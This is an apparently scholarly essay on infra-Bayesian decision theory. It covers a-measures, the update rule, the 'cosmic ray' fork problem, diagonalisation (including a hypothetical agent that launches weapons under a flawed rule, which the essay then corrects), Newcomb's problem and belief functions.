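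If the agent had learned that the marble was yellow, both bets would have been certain to win. So an agent that expects to learn whether the marble is yellow, and can switch bets afterwards, in effect holds bet III from the start. Its guarantee falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, because the agent's later preferences lead it to abandon a plan that it preferred earlier and has no reason to regret.

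The distribution on which the urn contains no blue marbles causes the switch. Before the update, it gave bet IV a value of 2/3, all of it from yellow. Conditioning on "not yellow" removes that contribution and leaves a value of 0. It also rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which hides the fact that this distribution gave "not yellow" a probability of only 1/3, while the distribution on which all 60 marbles are blue gave it a probability of 1. That difference has no effect on the lower expectation after the update.

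The tie at the fork arises in the same way. Under the distribution with q = 0, a right turn has a probability of only 0.001 and is worthless. Under the distribution with q = 1, it has a probability of 0.999 and a value of 0.5. When the agent conditions on going right, the worst-case rule uses only the q = 0 distribution, because it gives the lower value. When the agent conditions on going left, the two distributions switch roles. The agent therefore evaluates each path using the distribution that gave that path the lowest probability.

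In the urn case, the agent could avoid the switch by committing to bet IV before it hears anything. At the fork, commitment would not help an evidential agent, because it has to condition on each act to compare them. How it updates therefore matters as much as which distributions it starts with. An update that kept track of the probability each distribution gave the act could greatly reduce the q = 0 distribution's influence on the value of going right, and the infra-Bayesian update does roughly this.

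## How an infra-Bayesian agent updates on its own act

An infra-Bayesian agent judges its acts by the worst case, like the agents in the last section, but it updates differently. It keeps track of how probable each member of its set made the event it updates on, and it assigns a utility to the outcomes outside that event. When the event is the agent's own act, that utility is the highest possible. The agent therefore treats not performing the act as the best possible outcome, which looks perverse, but the reasons for it depend on what the agent compares when it chooses.

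### Agents smaller than their world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, published the theory in 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel with writing them up and filling out the proofs.

They developed it for a problem in learning theory called non-realizability. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, and most guarantees that it will learn to act well assume that one of those hypotheses is true. But the learner has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the learner. The real world is not that simple, because it contains the learner and perhaps even more complex agents. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that a Bayesian agent in effect gives probability 1 to the false claim that the world has low computational complexity, so its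 problems are unsurprising.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one feature of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of bits in which every other bit is 0 and the remaining bits follow no computable pattern. The agent can't work with any single distribution that describes the whole sequence, but it can use the set of all distributions on which every other bit is 0. It can also put ordinary prior probabilities on several such sets, taking the worst case within each set and averaging across the sets. If one of the sets contains the true distribution, the agent can learn this and exploit it.

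An agent also has difficulty modelling its own behaviour. Kosoy pointed out in the interview that nobody can give an agent a reliable prediction of its act if the agent might respond by doing the opposite. A theory built for worlds too complex to model may therefore also suit an agent reasoning about its own choice.

Most of the work so far is theoretical. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation, for simple problems with finitely many outcomes. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast learning algorithm for one class of repeated choices with credal sets and shows that several slightly more general classes are computationally intractable.

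### A-measures and infradistributions

The agent betting on Ellsberg's urn changed its mind because it conditioned each distribution separately, which discarded the probability each distribution gave the event and the utility expected if the event did not occur. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) explains that infra-Bayesian agents keep both by replacing distributions with a-measures.

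An a-measure is a pair (m, b). The first part, m, is a measure, which gives every outcome a weight of at least 0. It works like a probability distribution, except that the weights need not add up to 1. The second part, b, is a number of at least 0 that counts as guaranteed utility. If f(x) is the utility of outcome x, the a-measure gives f the value

m(f) + b, where m(f) = Σₓ m(x) · f(x)

From here on, utilities run from 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise. The lower expectation of f for a set Ψ of a-measures is

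ψ(f) = inf over (m, b) in Ψ of [m(f) + b]

where "inf" means the minimum, or the limit that the values approach if there is no minimum. An ordinary distribution p is the a-measure (p, 0), and a credal set is a set of such pairs. Until the agent updates, it can treat its beliefs as a credal set and ignore the second number.

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets several conditions. Two of them replace the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. If f is 0 for every outcome, its lower expectation must be 0, and if f is 1 for every outcome, its lower expectation must be 1. Most of the others make the set as large as possible without changing any lower expectation. Adding an a-measure that never gives the lowest value doesn't affect the agent's choices, so an infradistribution includes all such a-measures, and two sets with the same lower expectations become the same infradistribution.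 To make calculation easier, Aryal and colleagues store only the a-measures that can determine a lower expectation, which in their problems is a finite list.

ψ can also be treated directly, without a-measures, as a rule that assigns a value to each utility function. Kosoy prefers this view. For a single distribution the rule is linear, so a fair coin toss between two bets is worth the average of their values. For an infradistribution the rule is concave, so the toss may be worth more than that average, as it was for the bets on blue and yellow in Ellsberg's urn.

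### The update formula

Let L be 1 for outcomes inside the event and 0 for outcomes outside it. To update, the agent also needs a function g that gives the utility it will count for outcomes outside the event. The update then replaces

ψ(f) with ψ(L·f + (1 − L)·g)

In other words, the agent applies its old beliefs to a function that equals f inside the event and g outside it. For the individual a-measures, the same update replaces

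(m, b) with (m restricted to L, b + m((1 − L)·g))

The weight inside the event stays as it was. The weight outside it turns into guaranteed utility, at a rate set by g. The two forms agree because the new a-measure gives f the value

m(L·f) + b + m((1 − L)·g) = m(L·f + (1 − L)·g) + b

The right-hand side is the value the old a-measure gave to the combined function. Taking the lowest value across the set on each side gives the same number.

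With a single distribution and a fixed g, the second term adds the same constant to every f, so it does not change how the agent ranks its options within the event. Ordinary probability theory can therefore leave g out. With a set of a-measures, each may add a different constant, so g can affect which of them gives the lowest value.

The formula does not rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, a step that Bayesian updating doesn't strictly need either. Suppose an agent gives two hypotheses a prior probability of 1/2 each, and the hypotheses assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to an event. After the agent observes the event, the textbook method rescales each hypothesis to a total of 1 and changes the prior to 0.2 and 0.8. The agent could instead leave the prior at 1/2 and keep the cut-down measures, whose totals of 0.2 and 0.8 contain the same information as the revised prior. Every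 expected utility would then be half its textbook value, so the ranking of the options would be the same.

An agent with Knightian uncertainty has no prior over the members of its set, so only the size of each measure can hold that information. Rescaling each member separately would destroy it, so the agent rescales the whole set at once, which is harmless because it only changes the zero point and unit of utility. If ψ now stands for the updated beliefs, the agent subtracts ψ(0) from every value and divides by ψ(1) − ψ(0). This fails only when ψ(0) = ψ(1), which means that nothing that happens inside the event affects the worst case. The corresponding failure in ordinary probability theory is conditioning on an event of probability zero.

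Even this kind of rescaling can distort the agent's choice between acts. The agent updates once for each act and then compares the results. If it rescaled each result by a different factor, the results would no longer be on the same scale, so it compares the raw values.

### After an observation

If the event is an observation, g should be the utility that the agent's own plan would have earned in the cases it did not observe. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS, with these rewards:

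| Coin | The agent says | COPY | REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "Heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | "Tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | "Heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "Tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

When the coin lands tails, saying "tails" helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent plans to do that. If it also says "tails" when the coin lands heads, its expected reward is 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it says "heads" when the coin lands heads, its expected reward is 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The first plan guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5, and the second only 0.25, so the agent should always say "tails".

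Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2. An agent that conditions each one separately finds that either answer might earn 1 or 0, so it no longer has a reason to follow its plan. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps a weight of 0.5 on heads and adds what its plan would have earned on tails, which is 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS:

| After heads, the agent says | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
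|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as planned. Let f be the utility of a plan inside the event and g the utility of the same plan outside it. The values are the same as before the toss because L·f + (1 − L)·g is the utility of the whole plan. The update therefore gives every plan that agrees with the agent's own outside the event the same value it had at the start, so the agent has no reason to change its plan.

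The same update keeps the agent betting on Ellsberg's urn from switching bets when it learns that the marble is not yellow. Under the distribution with no blue marbles, yellow's contribution to bet IV still counts as guaranteed utility. The lower expectations stay at 2/3 for bet IV and 1/3 for bet III.

This consistency requires the agent to know what it would have done in situations that did not arise, and its best choice can depend on what it would have done. Suppose the agent in the coin example had foolishly planned to say "heads" when the coin landed tails. The guaranteed terms would then be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, the lower expectation would be 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so the agent should now say "heads".

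### Which utility to use for an act

The agent can't use its real utility in the same way when it updates on its own act. If g were equal to f, the combined function L·f + (1 − L)·f would just be f, so every act would have the same value, ψ(f), and the agent couldn't rank them.

The outcomes outside the event also represent something different when the event is the agent's own act. When the coin lands heads, the agent's plan for tails is still part of the policy it is evaluating. But when the agent evaluates going right, the outcomes in which it goes left belong to another option, which it will evaluate separately. It therefore needs a g that keeps the value of that option out of the calculation, and the simplest candidates are the constants 0 and 1.

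A g of 0 seems the more natural choice, since it simply discards the weight outside the event. But suppose an infradistribution consists of two distributions that give the event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Write v₁ and v₂ for the expected utilities they give conditional on the event. The updated values are

| | Distribution that gave the event 0.2 | Distribution that gave the event 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
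| g = 0 | 0.2 · v₁ | 0.8 · v₂ |
| g = 1 | 0.8 + 0.2 · v₁ | 0.2 + 0.8 · v₂ |

With g = 0, the first distribution has little weight left and no guaranteed utility, so its value is nearly always the lower one. The second distribution determines the lower expectation only if v₁ is more than four times v₂. The agent therefore evaluates the event mainly by the distribution under which it was improbable. Rescaling the whole set doesn't change which value is lower, because it multiplies both by the same number.

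With g = 1, the first distribution guarantees a utility of at least 0.8, while the second guarantees only 0.2. If v₁ is 0.3 and v₂ is 0.5, for example, the values are 0.86 and 0.60, so the second distribution determines the result. With g = 0, the values are 0.06 and 0.40, so the first determines it. The first distribution can still determine the result with g = 1, but only if v₁ falls short of 1 by more than four times as much as v₂ does. An agent that wants to know what would follow from an act should rely mostly on the distributions that made the act likely, so g = 1 is the better choice.

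The case for g = 1 is even stronger if the agent leaves its own act completely open. Suppose its set contains, for each act, one distribution on which it is certain to perform that act. When it evaluates act a with g = 0, every distribution on which it does something else becomes (0, 0), with no weight and no guaranteed utility. The lower expectation is then 0 for every act, however good or bad. With g = 1, those distributions become (0, 1) and have a value of 1, so they never lower the result. The value of a is then its expected utility under the distribution on which the agent performs a.

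If the agent has only a single distribution, the 1-update has a bias of its own. Conditional on a, the distribution gives an expected utility of V(a), the evidential value, and the updated value is

P(a) · V(a) + (1 − P(a)) = 1 − P(a) · (1 − V(a))

The less likely the agent thinks it is to perform an act, the closer the act's value is to 1. If the agent rescaled each result separately, it would subtract 1 − P(a), divide by P(a) and be left with V(a). An infra-Bayesian agent with one distribution thus differs from an evidential agent only in that it does not rescale. (The 0-update has the opposite bias. It gives P(a) · V(a), which favours whatever the agent already expects to do.)

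The result can also depend on the maximum of the utility scale. Suppose the agent gives one act a credence of 0.6 and an evidential value of 0.9, and another a credence of 0.4 and an evidential value of 0.8. With a maximum utility of 1, the 1-update gives them values of 0.94 and 0.92. If the maximum were 2 and the agent used 2 for g, the values would be 1.34 and 1.52, and the agent would choose the second act even though the utility of every actual outcome was the same. Ordinary expected utility does not depend on the maximum in this way, and neither do the values assigned by the agent that leaves its act completely open.

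### Contradiction as the best outcome

The 1-update also follows from a rule about contradictions. Once the agent supposes that it performs an act, any outcome in which it does something else is impossible. The rule replaces impossible outcomes with a contradiction, which infra-Bayesians write as ⊥, and leaves possible ones unchanged.

A contradiction has maximum utility because the agent judges a set by its minimum. Gaining information rules out members of the set, which can't lower the minimum. A contradiction rules out every member, so it has the highest possible lower expectation, which is 1 for every f if utilities run from 0 to 1. It is represented by the a-measure (0, 1), which puts no weight on any outcome and guarantees a utility of 1. Similarly, in proof-based decision theory, if an agent can derive a contradiction from the assumption that it takes some act, it can also prove that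 the act brings the best possible result, because everything follows from a contradiction.

The exact claim is that replacing impossible outcomes with ⊥ is the same operation as the 1-update. To prove it, let K be a rule that assigns a belief to each outcome x:

- If x is inside the event, K(x) is certainty that x happens, so it gives f the value f(x).
- If x is outside the event, K(x) is ⊥, so it gives f the value 1.

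To apply the rule to its old beliefs, the agent works out the value that K(x) gives to f for each x, and then takes the lower expectation of those values. They equal f(x) inside the event and 1 outside it, so together they form the function L·f + (1 − L)·1. Its lower expectation is

ψ(L·f + (1 − L)·1)

which is the update formula with g = 1. This holds for every f, so the two operations are the same.

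The high utility of a contradiction seems less strange in terms of losses. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, part of the newer introduction to the theory, the agent minimises its largest expected loss. The basic objects are measures whose total is at most 1, and any missing weight is interpreted as the probability of a logical contradiction. A complete contradiction has no weight, so its expected loss is zero. If loss is 1 minus utility, the single-distribution formula above becomes P(a) · (1 − V(a)), which counts the expected loss only from outcomes in which the agent performs the act. This version needs no separate term for guaranteed utility and no reward for escaping a prediction.

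### Unbounded utilities

In another version of the theory, utilities can be any real number, with no fixed maximum, and the empty set represents a contradiction. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the agent always takes the minimum over its set, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite. Replacing impossible outcomes with this contradiction amounts to setting g to infinity.

The resulting update is much more drastic. If an a-measure puts any weight outside the event, that weight turns into infinite guaranteed utility, so the a-measure can never give the lowest value. The agent in effect discards every a-measure that does not lie wholly on the event, even a distribution that gives the event a probability of 0.999999. In the 0.2 and 0.8 example, it would discard both distributions, leaving the empty set and an infinite value.

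Under the 1-update, a distribution loses influence gradually as the probability it gives the act falls, but under the infinite update it loses all influence as soon as that probability is below 1. If the agent has a single distribution that gives every act some chance, every act has infinite value and the agent can't rank them. It can compare its acts only if, for each act, its set contains an a-measure that puts no weight on any other act.

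## Three ways to encode the cosmic ray problem

Before an infra-Bayesian agent can choose a path, somebody has to turn the story of the two paths into an infradistribution. This step is the encoding of the problem, and the story leaves room for more than one. Diffractor, whose 2021 version supplied the utilities of 0.5 and 0.4, worked through three encodings. The agent goes right in one, left in the next and right again in the last, and only the last gives it a good reason to go right. All three use the same four outcomes:

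| Outcome | What happens | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| L | The agent goes left, no ray | 0.4 |
| LC | The agent goes left because of a ray | 0 |
| R | The agent goes right, no ray | 0.5 |
| RC | The agent goes right because of a ray | 0 |

An expression such as 0.999L + 0.001RC stands for the distribution that assigns probability 0.999 to L and 0.001 to RC. In each encoding, the agent evaluates a path with the 1-update, which keeps the weight on that path unchanged and turns all other weight into guaranteed utility.

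### A single forecast

The simplest encoding copies the credences of the trapped evidential agent into one distribution, 0.999L + 0.001RC. The 1-update then gives:

| Updating on | A-measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Going left | (0.999L, 0.001) | 0.999 · 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006 |
| Going right | (0.001RC, 0.999) | 0.001 · 0 + 0.999 = 0.999 |

The agent prefers going right by a wide margin, so it avoids the trap that caught the evidential agent. But the utility of an unharmed right turn, 0.5, does not enter the calculation, because R has no probability. The agent would still go right if that utility were 0.

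What moves it is the formula for a single distribution from the last section. For an act with a credence of p and a conditional utility of u, the formula gives a value of

1 − p(1 − u)

The quantity p(1 − u) is the act's expected shortfall from the best possible utility, and the agent picks the act with the smallest shortfall. An act can have a small shortfall because it is good, with u close to 1, or merely because it is unlikely, with p close to 0. Going left has a shortfall of 0.999 · 0.6 = 0.5994. Going right has the lowest possible utility, 0, but its shortfall is only 0.001 · 1 = 0.001.

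This is diagonalisation, since the agent takes the act because its own beliefs made the act improbable. Proof-based and logical-inductor agents do something similar, but only with acts they are certain, or very nearly certain, not to take. The 1-update has this effect over a much wider range of credences. If every right turn again comes from a ray, the agent prefers the right path until its credence in a right turn rises to 0.375, where both acts have a value of 0.625.

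Diffractor points out that an agent like this can't really have been so unlikely to go right. The author's own calculation, which ignores the rays because they hardly matter here, finds what the agent could consistently expect. Let q be the agent's credence that it will intend to go right, as before. The shortfalls are 0.5q for going right and 0.6(1 − q) for going left, which are equal when q is 6/11, or about 0.545. Below that figure the agent goes right, and above it the agent goes left, so an agent confident that it will go one way goes the other. The only consistent credence is 6/11, with the agent choosing at random and going right with that probability. Its expected utility is then about 0.454, compared with 0.3996 for an agent that always means to go left and 0.4995 for one that always means to go right.

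The agent has therefore escaped the evidential agent's self-fulfilling forecasts, though not in a way that anybody would design on purpose.

### Launching nuclear weapons because one expected not to

Diffractor raises the obvious worry about acts that an agent really should not take. It would be bad, for instance, if an agent launched nuclear weapons because it had been confident that it wouldn't. Some illustrative numbers show how easily this happens. Let launching have a utility of 0 and refraining 0.9, and let the agent's credence in launching be 0.001. With a single distribution,

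value of launching = 1 − 0.001 · (1 − 0) = 0.999

value of refraining = 1 − 0.999 · (1 − 0.9) = 0.9001

and the agent launches. An evidential agent with the same credences would compare 0 with 0.9 and refrain, so in this case the 1-update does far worse than the theory it was supposed to improve on.

More self-knowledge would not make the agent safe. It prefers launching whenever its credence in launching is below 1/11, or about 9%, so if its forecast adjusted to its behaviour, it would settle into launching about one time in eleven. Raising the utility of refraining to 0.99 lowers the threshold to about 1%. The incentive to launch disappears only if refraining has a utility of exactly 1, making it the best possible outcome.

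The cure is to stop assigning the act a single probability and to give each act a distribution of its own. Let N stand for refraining and W for launching, and let the set contain two distributions, one certain of N and one certain of W:

| Updating on | From N | From W | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refraining | (N, 0), value 0.9 | (0, 1), value 1 | 0.9 |
| Launching | (0, 1), value 1 | (W, 0), value 0 | 0 |

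Now the agent refrains, because only the distribution on which it launches counts when it considers launching.

For a set of distributions, the value of an act is the smallest value of 1 − p(1 − u) in the set, so the largest shortfall, p(1 − u), determines it. Diagonalisation therefore dominates only if every distribution in the set makes the act improbable. A single distribution in which the agent is sure to perform the act removes the incentive to diagonalise.

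A distribution that makes the act unlikely can still influence the agent if the act's expected utility under it is low enough. In Diffractor's example, an act is certain under one distribution, with a utility of 0.8, and has a probability of 0.3 under another, with a utility of 0.1. The shortfalls from a utility of 1, weighted by the act's probability, are 1 · 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.27. The agent uses the larger shortfall, so it values the act at 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, slightly less than the 0.8 it would assign using only the first distribution.

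The solution still works if the agent is unsure which hypothesis about itself is right. Suppose it gives prior weight 0.1 to a hypothesis on which it certainly refrains, and 0.9 to the two-distribution set above. Launching is then worth 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1, far less than refraining. If the hypothesis with weight 0.1 were instead the single forecast of 0.999, the result would be almost the same, and the agent would prefer to launch only if that hypothesis's weight rose above about 0.9. This is somewhat reassuring, although a designer might reasonably want a larger margin for a decision of this kind.

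### Rays that come whenever the agent goes right

Applying the same cure to the two paths takes some care, because there are two ways to write the distribution on which the agent goes right. In one, the agent is certain to go right and certain to suffer a ray. The set is {L, RC}, and the update gives:

| Updating on | From L | From RC | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going left | (L, 0), value 0.4 | (0, 1), value 1 | 0.4 |
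| Going right | (0, 1), value 1 | (RC, 0), value 0 | 0 |

The agent goes left, with the same two values as the trapped evidential agent. Diffractor nevertheless regards this as the correct choice. The set leaves the agent free to go either way, but its only way of going right includes a ray, so in this encoding going right brings about the ray. Going left is reasonable here for the same reason it would be if a device at the fork fired at everyone who turned right.

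The trapped agent's situation is different because the ray causes the right turn rather than resulting from it. This agent and one facing the device both have a conditional credence of 1 in a ray given a right turn, so EDT gives them the same advice, since its formula uses only that credence. An infra-Bayesian modeller can represent this difference by putting the alternatives into the set as separate distributions when the act is open, and putting chance events inside a distribution with their probabilities. The set {L, RC} cannot represent the 0.001 chance, so it does not describe rays that strike rarely and at random.

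### Rays that strike at random

The encoding for rare rays also has one distribution for each path, but each distribution describes what happens if the agent *intends* to take that path. An agent that means to go left does so unharmed 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise goes right because of a ray. The same holds with the directions reversed. The set is therefore {0.999L + 0.001RC, 0.999R + 0.001LC}:

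| Updating on | From 0.999L + 0.001RC | From 0.999R + 0.001LC | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going left | (0.999L, 0.001), value 0.4006 | (0.001LC, 0.999), value 0.999 | 0.4006 |
| Going right | (0.001RC, 0.999), value 0.999 | (0.999R, 0.001), value 0.5005 | 0.5005 |

This time the agent goes right because the right path is better. If an unharmed right turn were worth 0.3 instead of 0.5, the value of going right would be 0.3007 and the agent would go left. The agent with a single forecast would go right in either case.

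The set still contains the trapped agent's distribution, 0.999L + 0.001RC, which is the only one on which going right is a disaster. But this distribution gives the disaster a probability of only 0.001, so its value after the update on going right is 0.999, and the worst-case rule does not select it.

Including every intermediate forecast would make no difference. The distribution for any credence q in intending to go right is a weighted average of these two, and adding weighted averages to a set doesn't change its lower expectations. So this agent is in effect the same as the one with a forecast anywhere from 0 to 1, for which conditioning each distribution separately produced a tie.

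### Testing the answer

The two values in the last table, 0.4006 and 0.5005, are each 0.001 higher than the causal values of the two paths. This is because, when the agent evaluates going right, the cases where it means to go right but a ray sends it left fall outside the event. The 1-update assigns these cases a perfect utility of 1, although they are among the worst outcomes. The error cancels if the chance of a ray is the same on both sides, but nothing guarantees that it will be.

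The tests that follow are the author's own calculations. Suppose both paths are worth 0.4 to an unharmed agent, but the right path is more exposed, so that a ray diverts one in ten agents that intend to go right and only one in 1,000 that intend to go left. Going left is better, with an expected value of 0.3996 against 0.36 for going right. But the distribution for an agent that intends to go right is 0.9R + 0.1LC, and updating on going right gives it a value of 0.9 · 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46, compared with 0.4006 for going left. The agent therefore goes right, because the higher chance of being diverted raises the value it calculates for that path.

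The infinite update makes this worse because it discards every distribution with any weight outside the event. Both distributions in the encoding for random rays put some weight on each path, so the agent discards both whichever path it considers. Each path then has infinite value, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. With any finite maximum utility M, both values rise by 0.001 · M and the agent correctly prefers right by 0.0999, but this difference is lost when the maximum is infinite. The set {L, RC} avoids the problem because each of its distributions lies wholly on one path. Its values under the infinite update are still 0.4 and 0.

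The modeller can fix both faults by recording the agent's decision as part of each outcome and having the agent update on the decision instead of the movement. The distribution for an agent that decides to go right then lies entirely inside the event it updates on, including the cases where a ray sends it left, which keep their true utility of 0. In the original problem, the values become 0.4995 for right and 0.3996 for left. In the version with the more exposed path, they are 0.36 for right and 0.3996 for left, so the agent goes left to avoid the rays. Both updates give these values.

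Evidentialists also moved from acts to decisions, and the move has the same weak point here. If a ray can corrupt the decision, an agent otherwise set to decide on the left path will occasionally decide on the right one, so some probability again goes to corrupted decisions to go right. One advantage the infra-Bayesian agent has over the evidentialist is that its set includes a distribution on which it decides to go right without corruption, so it never has to calculate the value of that decision from 0/0.

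Diagonalisation can return if the agent's set of distributions leaves its act only slightly open. Suppose a designer lets the agent keep some knowledge of its habits, and every distribution in the set gives going right a probability of at most 5%. Then going right has a value of at least 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, even if it always leads to ruin. Going left is worth at most 0.4006 as long as the set still includes 0.999L + 0.001RC, so the agent goes right, and it does so because it did not expect to.

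A higher cap helps only up to a point. Leaving rays aside, let the right path be worth 0.3 and the left 0.4, so that the agent ought to go left. With a cap of c on the probability of going right, the right path has a value of 1 − 0.7c, which is below 0.4 only if c is above about 0.86. In general, an agent turns down an act with utility u in favour of a better one with utility v only if

c > (1 − v) / (1 − u)

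The cap must exceed 10% for launching and refraining to be ranked correctly. The closer two acts are in utility, the closer the cap must be to 1, so only a set that leaves each act fully open will rank every pair correctly.

This also limits what the agent may learn about itself. An agent with the encoding for random rays will go right in 999 choices out of 1,000. If it concluded from its record that its probability of going left was at most 5%, going left would have a value of at least 0.95, and it would go left instead. Inertia, the inability to learn from a starting range of 0 to 1, counts as a defect when an agent is learning about a coin, but here it prevents the agent from drawing the conclusion that would make it go left.

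### Why the agent should not forecast its own act

Diffractor argues that an agent should have Knightian uncertainty about its own choice, even though this seems to mean ignoring good evidence when the agent has 1,000 past choices to go on. The agent can read the result of whatever computation went into a forecast of its choice, compute further, and then do something the forecast made unlikely. An agent using the 1-update tends to behave this way. The agent is therefore in the position of an adversary with more computing power than went into its own forecasts. Kosoy makes a similar point, that an agent might respond to a prediction by doing the opposite.

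This argument is somewhat circular, since the agent acts against its forecasts only because it uses the 1-update. The trapped evidential agent can also read its own forecast, but it acts as forecast. So the argument shows that Knightian uncertainty about one's act suits the 1-update, but gives no separate reason to adopt the two together.

A single probability could be accurate for such an agent, since a forecast of 0.545 would be correct if the agent chose at random in that proportion. A better objection to that forecast than inaccuracy is that an agent acting on it gets about 0.454, when it could have gotten 0.4995.

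An onlooker who knew the agent's encoding could predict a right turn with 0.999 confidence. The agent still treats its own action as uncertain because it has to compare its options as if each were available, and a forecast that favours one of them distorts the comparison.

### Whether the modeller chooses the verdict

All three encodings use the same fork and the same utilities, yet the agent goes right in two of them and left in the other. A sceptic can fairly ask whether the theory has solved anything. On this view, the modeller determines what the agent does by choosing which distributions go into the set.

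The complaint applies most strongly to the encoding that works best. Under the distribution 0.999R + 0.001LC, an agent that intends to go right will nearly always arrive unharmed. The trapped evidential agent lacked this information because it gave no credence to going right on purpose. A causal agent uses the same information when it sets its act to "right" and works out the effects. So one might say that the infra-Bayesian agent agrees with CDT here because someone gave it the causal theorist's judgement about what would happen.

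The one working implementation shows how much a modeller may have to supply. When Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, they gave it every payoff and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so that, in their words, "there is nothing to be learned". They also gave it a formula that makes the probability of each prediction depend on the agent's own policy. With this formula, the agent takes only the opaque box when the predictor is accurate enough. If they had entered a fixed probability instead, taking both boxes would have come out ahead however accurate they called the predictor.

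The defence is that the encodings describe different situations, and a good theory should give different advice in each. The agent should go left if the ray comes whenever it turns right, but not if rays strike at random. The original story gives only the single figure of 0.999, which does not settle which case the agent is in. The modeller has to find out in order to write down a set.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes a parallel argument about Newcomb's problem. Neal holds that the debate has lasted 57 years because people don't ask how the predictor works, though the right choice depends on it. A predictor that relied on ordinary statistical patterns could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, and participants should then take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor, Neal argues, would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. Someone making the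 choice could not then tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation, and even CDT would have her take only the opaque box, since her choice might be what causes the box to be filled.

But some readings of a problem are better than others. Wolpert and Benford claimed in 2011 that Newcomb's problem is incompletely specified, because the prediction can be read as either dependent on the choice or independent of it. Neal replied that the independent reading drops the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill.

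All three encodings of the cosmic ray problem have trouble meeting the same standard. Two features define the story: rays are rare and strike regardless of what the agent intends, and the agent is nearly certain that it will go left. The set {L, RC} drops the rare, random rays. The single distribution 0.999L + 0.001RC keeps the agent's near-certainty, but the agent then goes right for a reason that would also lead it to launch missiles. The encoding for random rays keeps the rays as they were but drops the near-certainty. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore reaches the better path because it lacks the trapped agent's beliefs, not because it reasons well from them. The theory contributes an account of how an agent can evaluate its acts without those beliefs.

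An evidentialist could reject the same premise, and some do, but would still need a rule for choosing without a forecast. The infra-Bayesian update breaks the tie that separate conditioning left, and doesn't require picking the endpoints of a range.

The defence is weaker where people agree on all the facts but still disagree about what the agent should do. Suppose a highly reliable predictor fires the ray before the agent chooses, but only if it predicts a right turn. An evidentialist would encode this as {L, RC}, because an agent that goes right will almost certainly have been struck by a ray. A causal theorist would object that the ray has already struck or it hasn't, and would assign it the same probability for both paths. The update rule doesn't settle which of them is correct, so whoever writes down the set takes a side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem before the agent begins to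 calculate.

At the ordinary fork the question is one of fact, and the agent can hold both encodings as hypotheses and let experience decide. This last calculation is again the author's own. Let w be the prior weight on {L, RC}, with the rest on the encoding for random rays. Then

value of going left = 0.4w + 0.4006(1 − w)

value of going right = 0 · w + 0.5005(1 − w)

and the agent goes right if w is below about 0.2. One unharmed right turn would then rule out {L, RC} for good, since that set gives R no probability. If w is above 0.2, the agent goes left and never finds out, which looks like the old trap. But the belief that now holds it back is a belief about the path, that going right brings a ray, and the agent's forecast of its own choice plays no part. A causal agent with the same doubt about the path would also stay on the left once its credence passed about 0.2.

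## When the policy is an input: belief functions, Newcomb's problem and the limits of the approach

In each of the three encodings, the hypothesis described the agent's own act as well as the rest of the world, so the agent could compare its options only by updating on them one at a time. This updating caused the diagonalisation and added a stray 0.001 to the value of each path. A belief function maps each policy the agent could follow to the agent's uncertainty about what would then happen. Because the policy is an input, the agent can evaluate it without updating on it or assigning any credence to following it.

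### Two kinds of hypothesis

A policy is a plan that specifies what the agent does after every possible sequence of observations. A history is a full record of what the agent does and observes.

A hypothesis about the whole world is an infradistribution over ways the world, including the agent, could be. To work out what would follow from a policy, the agent needs a rule that picks out the worlds in which it follows that policy, and then it performs the 1-update on them. A belief function Θ takes the policy as an input instead. For each policy π, Θ(π) is a set of a-measures over histories, and the value of π is the lower expectation of utility for that set.

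At the fork with rare, random rays, the belief function is

Θ(intend right) = {0.999R + 0.001LC}

Θ(intend left) = {0.999L + 0.001RC}

Each set has a single member, so its lower expectation is an ordinary expected utility, which is 0.4995 for intending right and 0.3996 for intending left. The agent therefore goes right. It has not conditioned on anything, so it cannot run into 0/0 and does not convert any weight into guaranteed utility. The two figures are the causal values of the paths and also the values an evidentialist gets by conditioning on the decision.

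The input has to be the intention, because a policy's value must not depend on histories it cannot produce. If the policy were "move right", the outcome LC, in which the agent moves left, could not occur under it. The modeller therefore treats the agent's output as its act and the ray's interference as a later event. A ray that corrupts the deliberation is harder to model this way, since an agent it has struck may not be following the policy.

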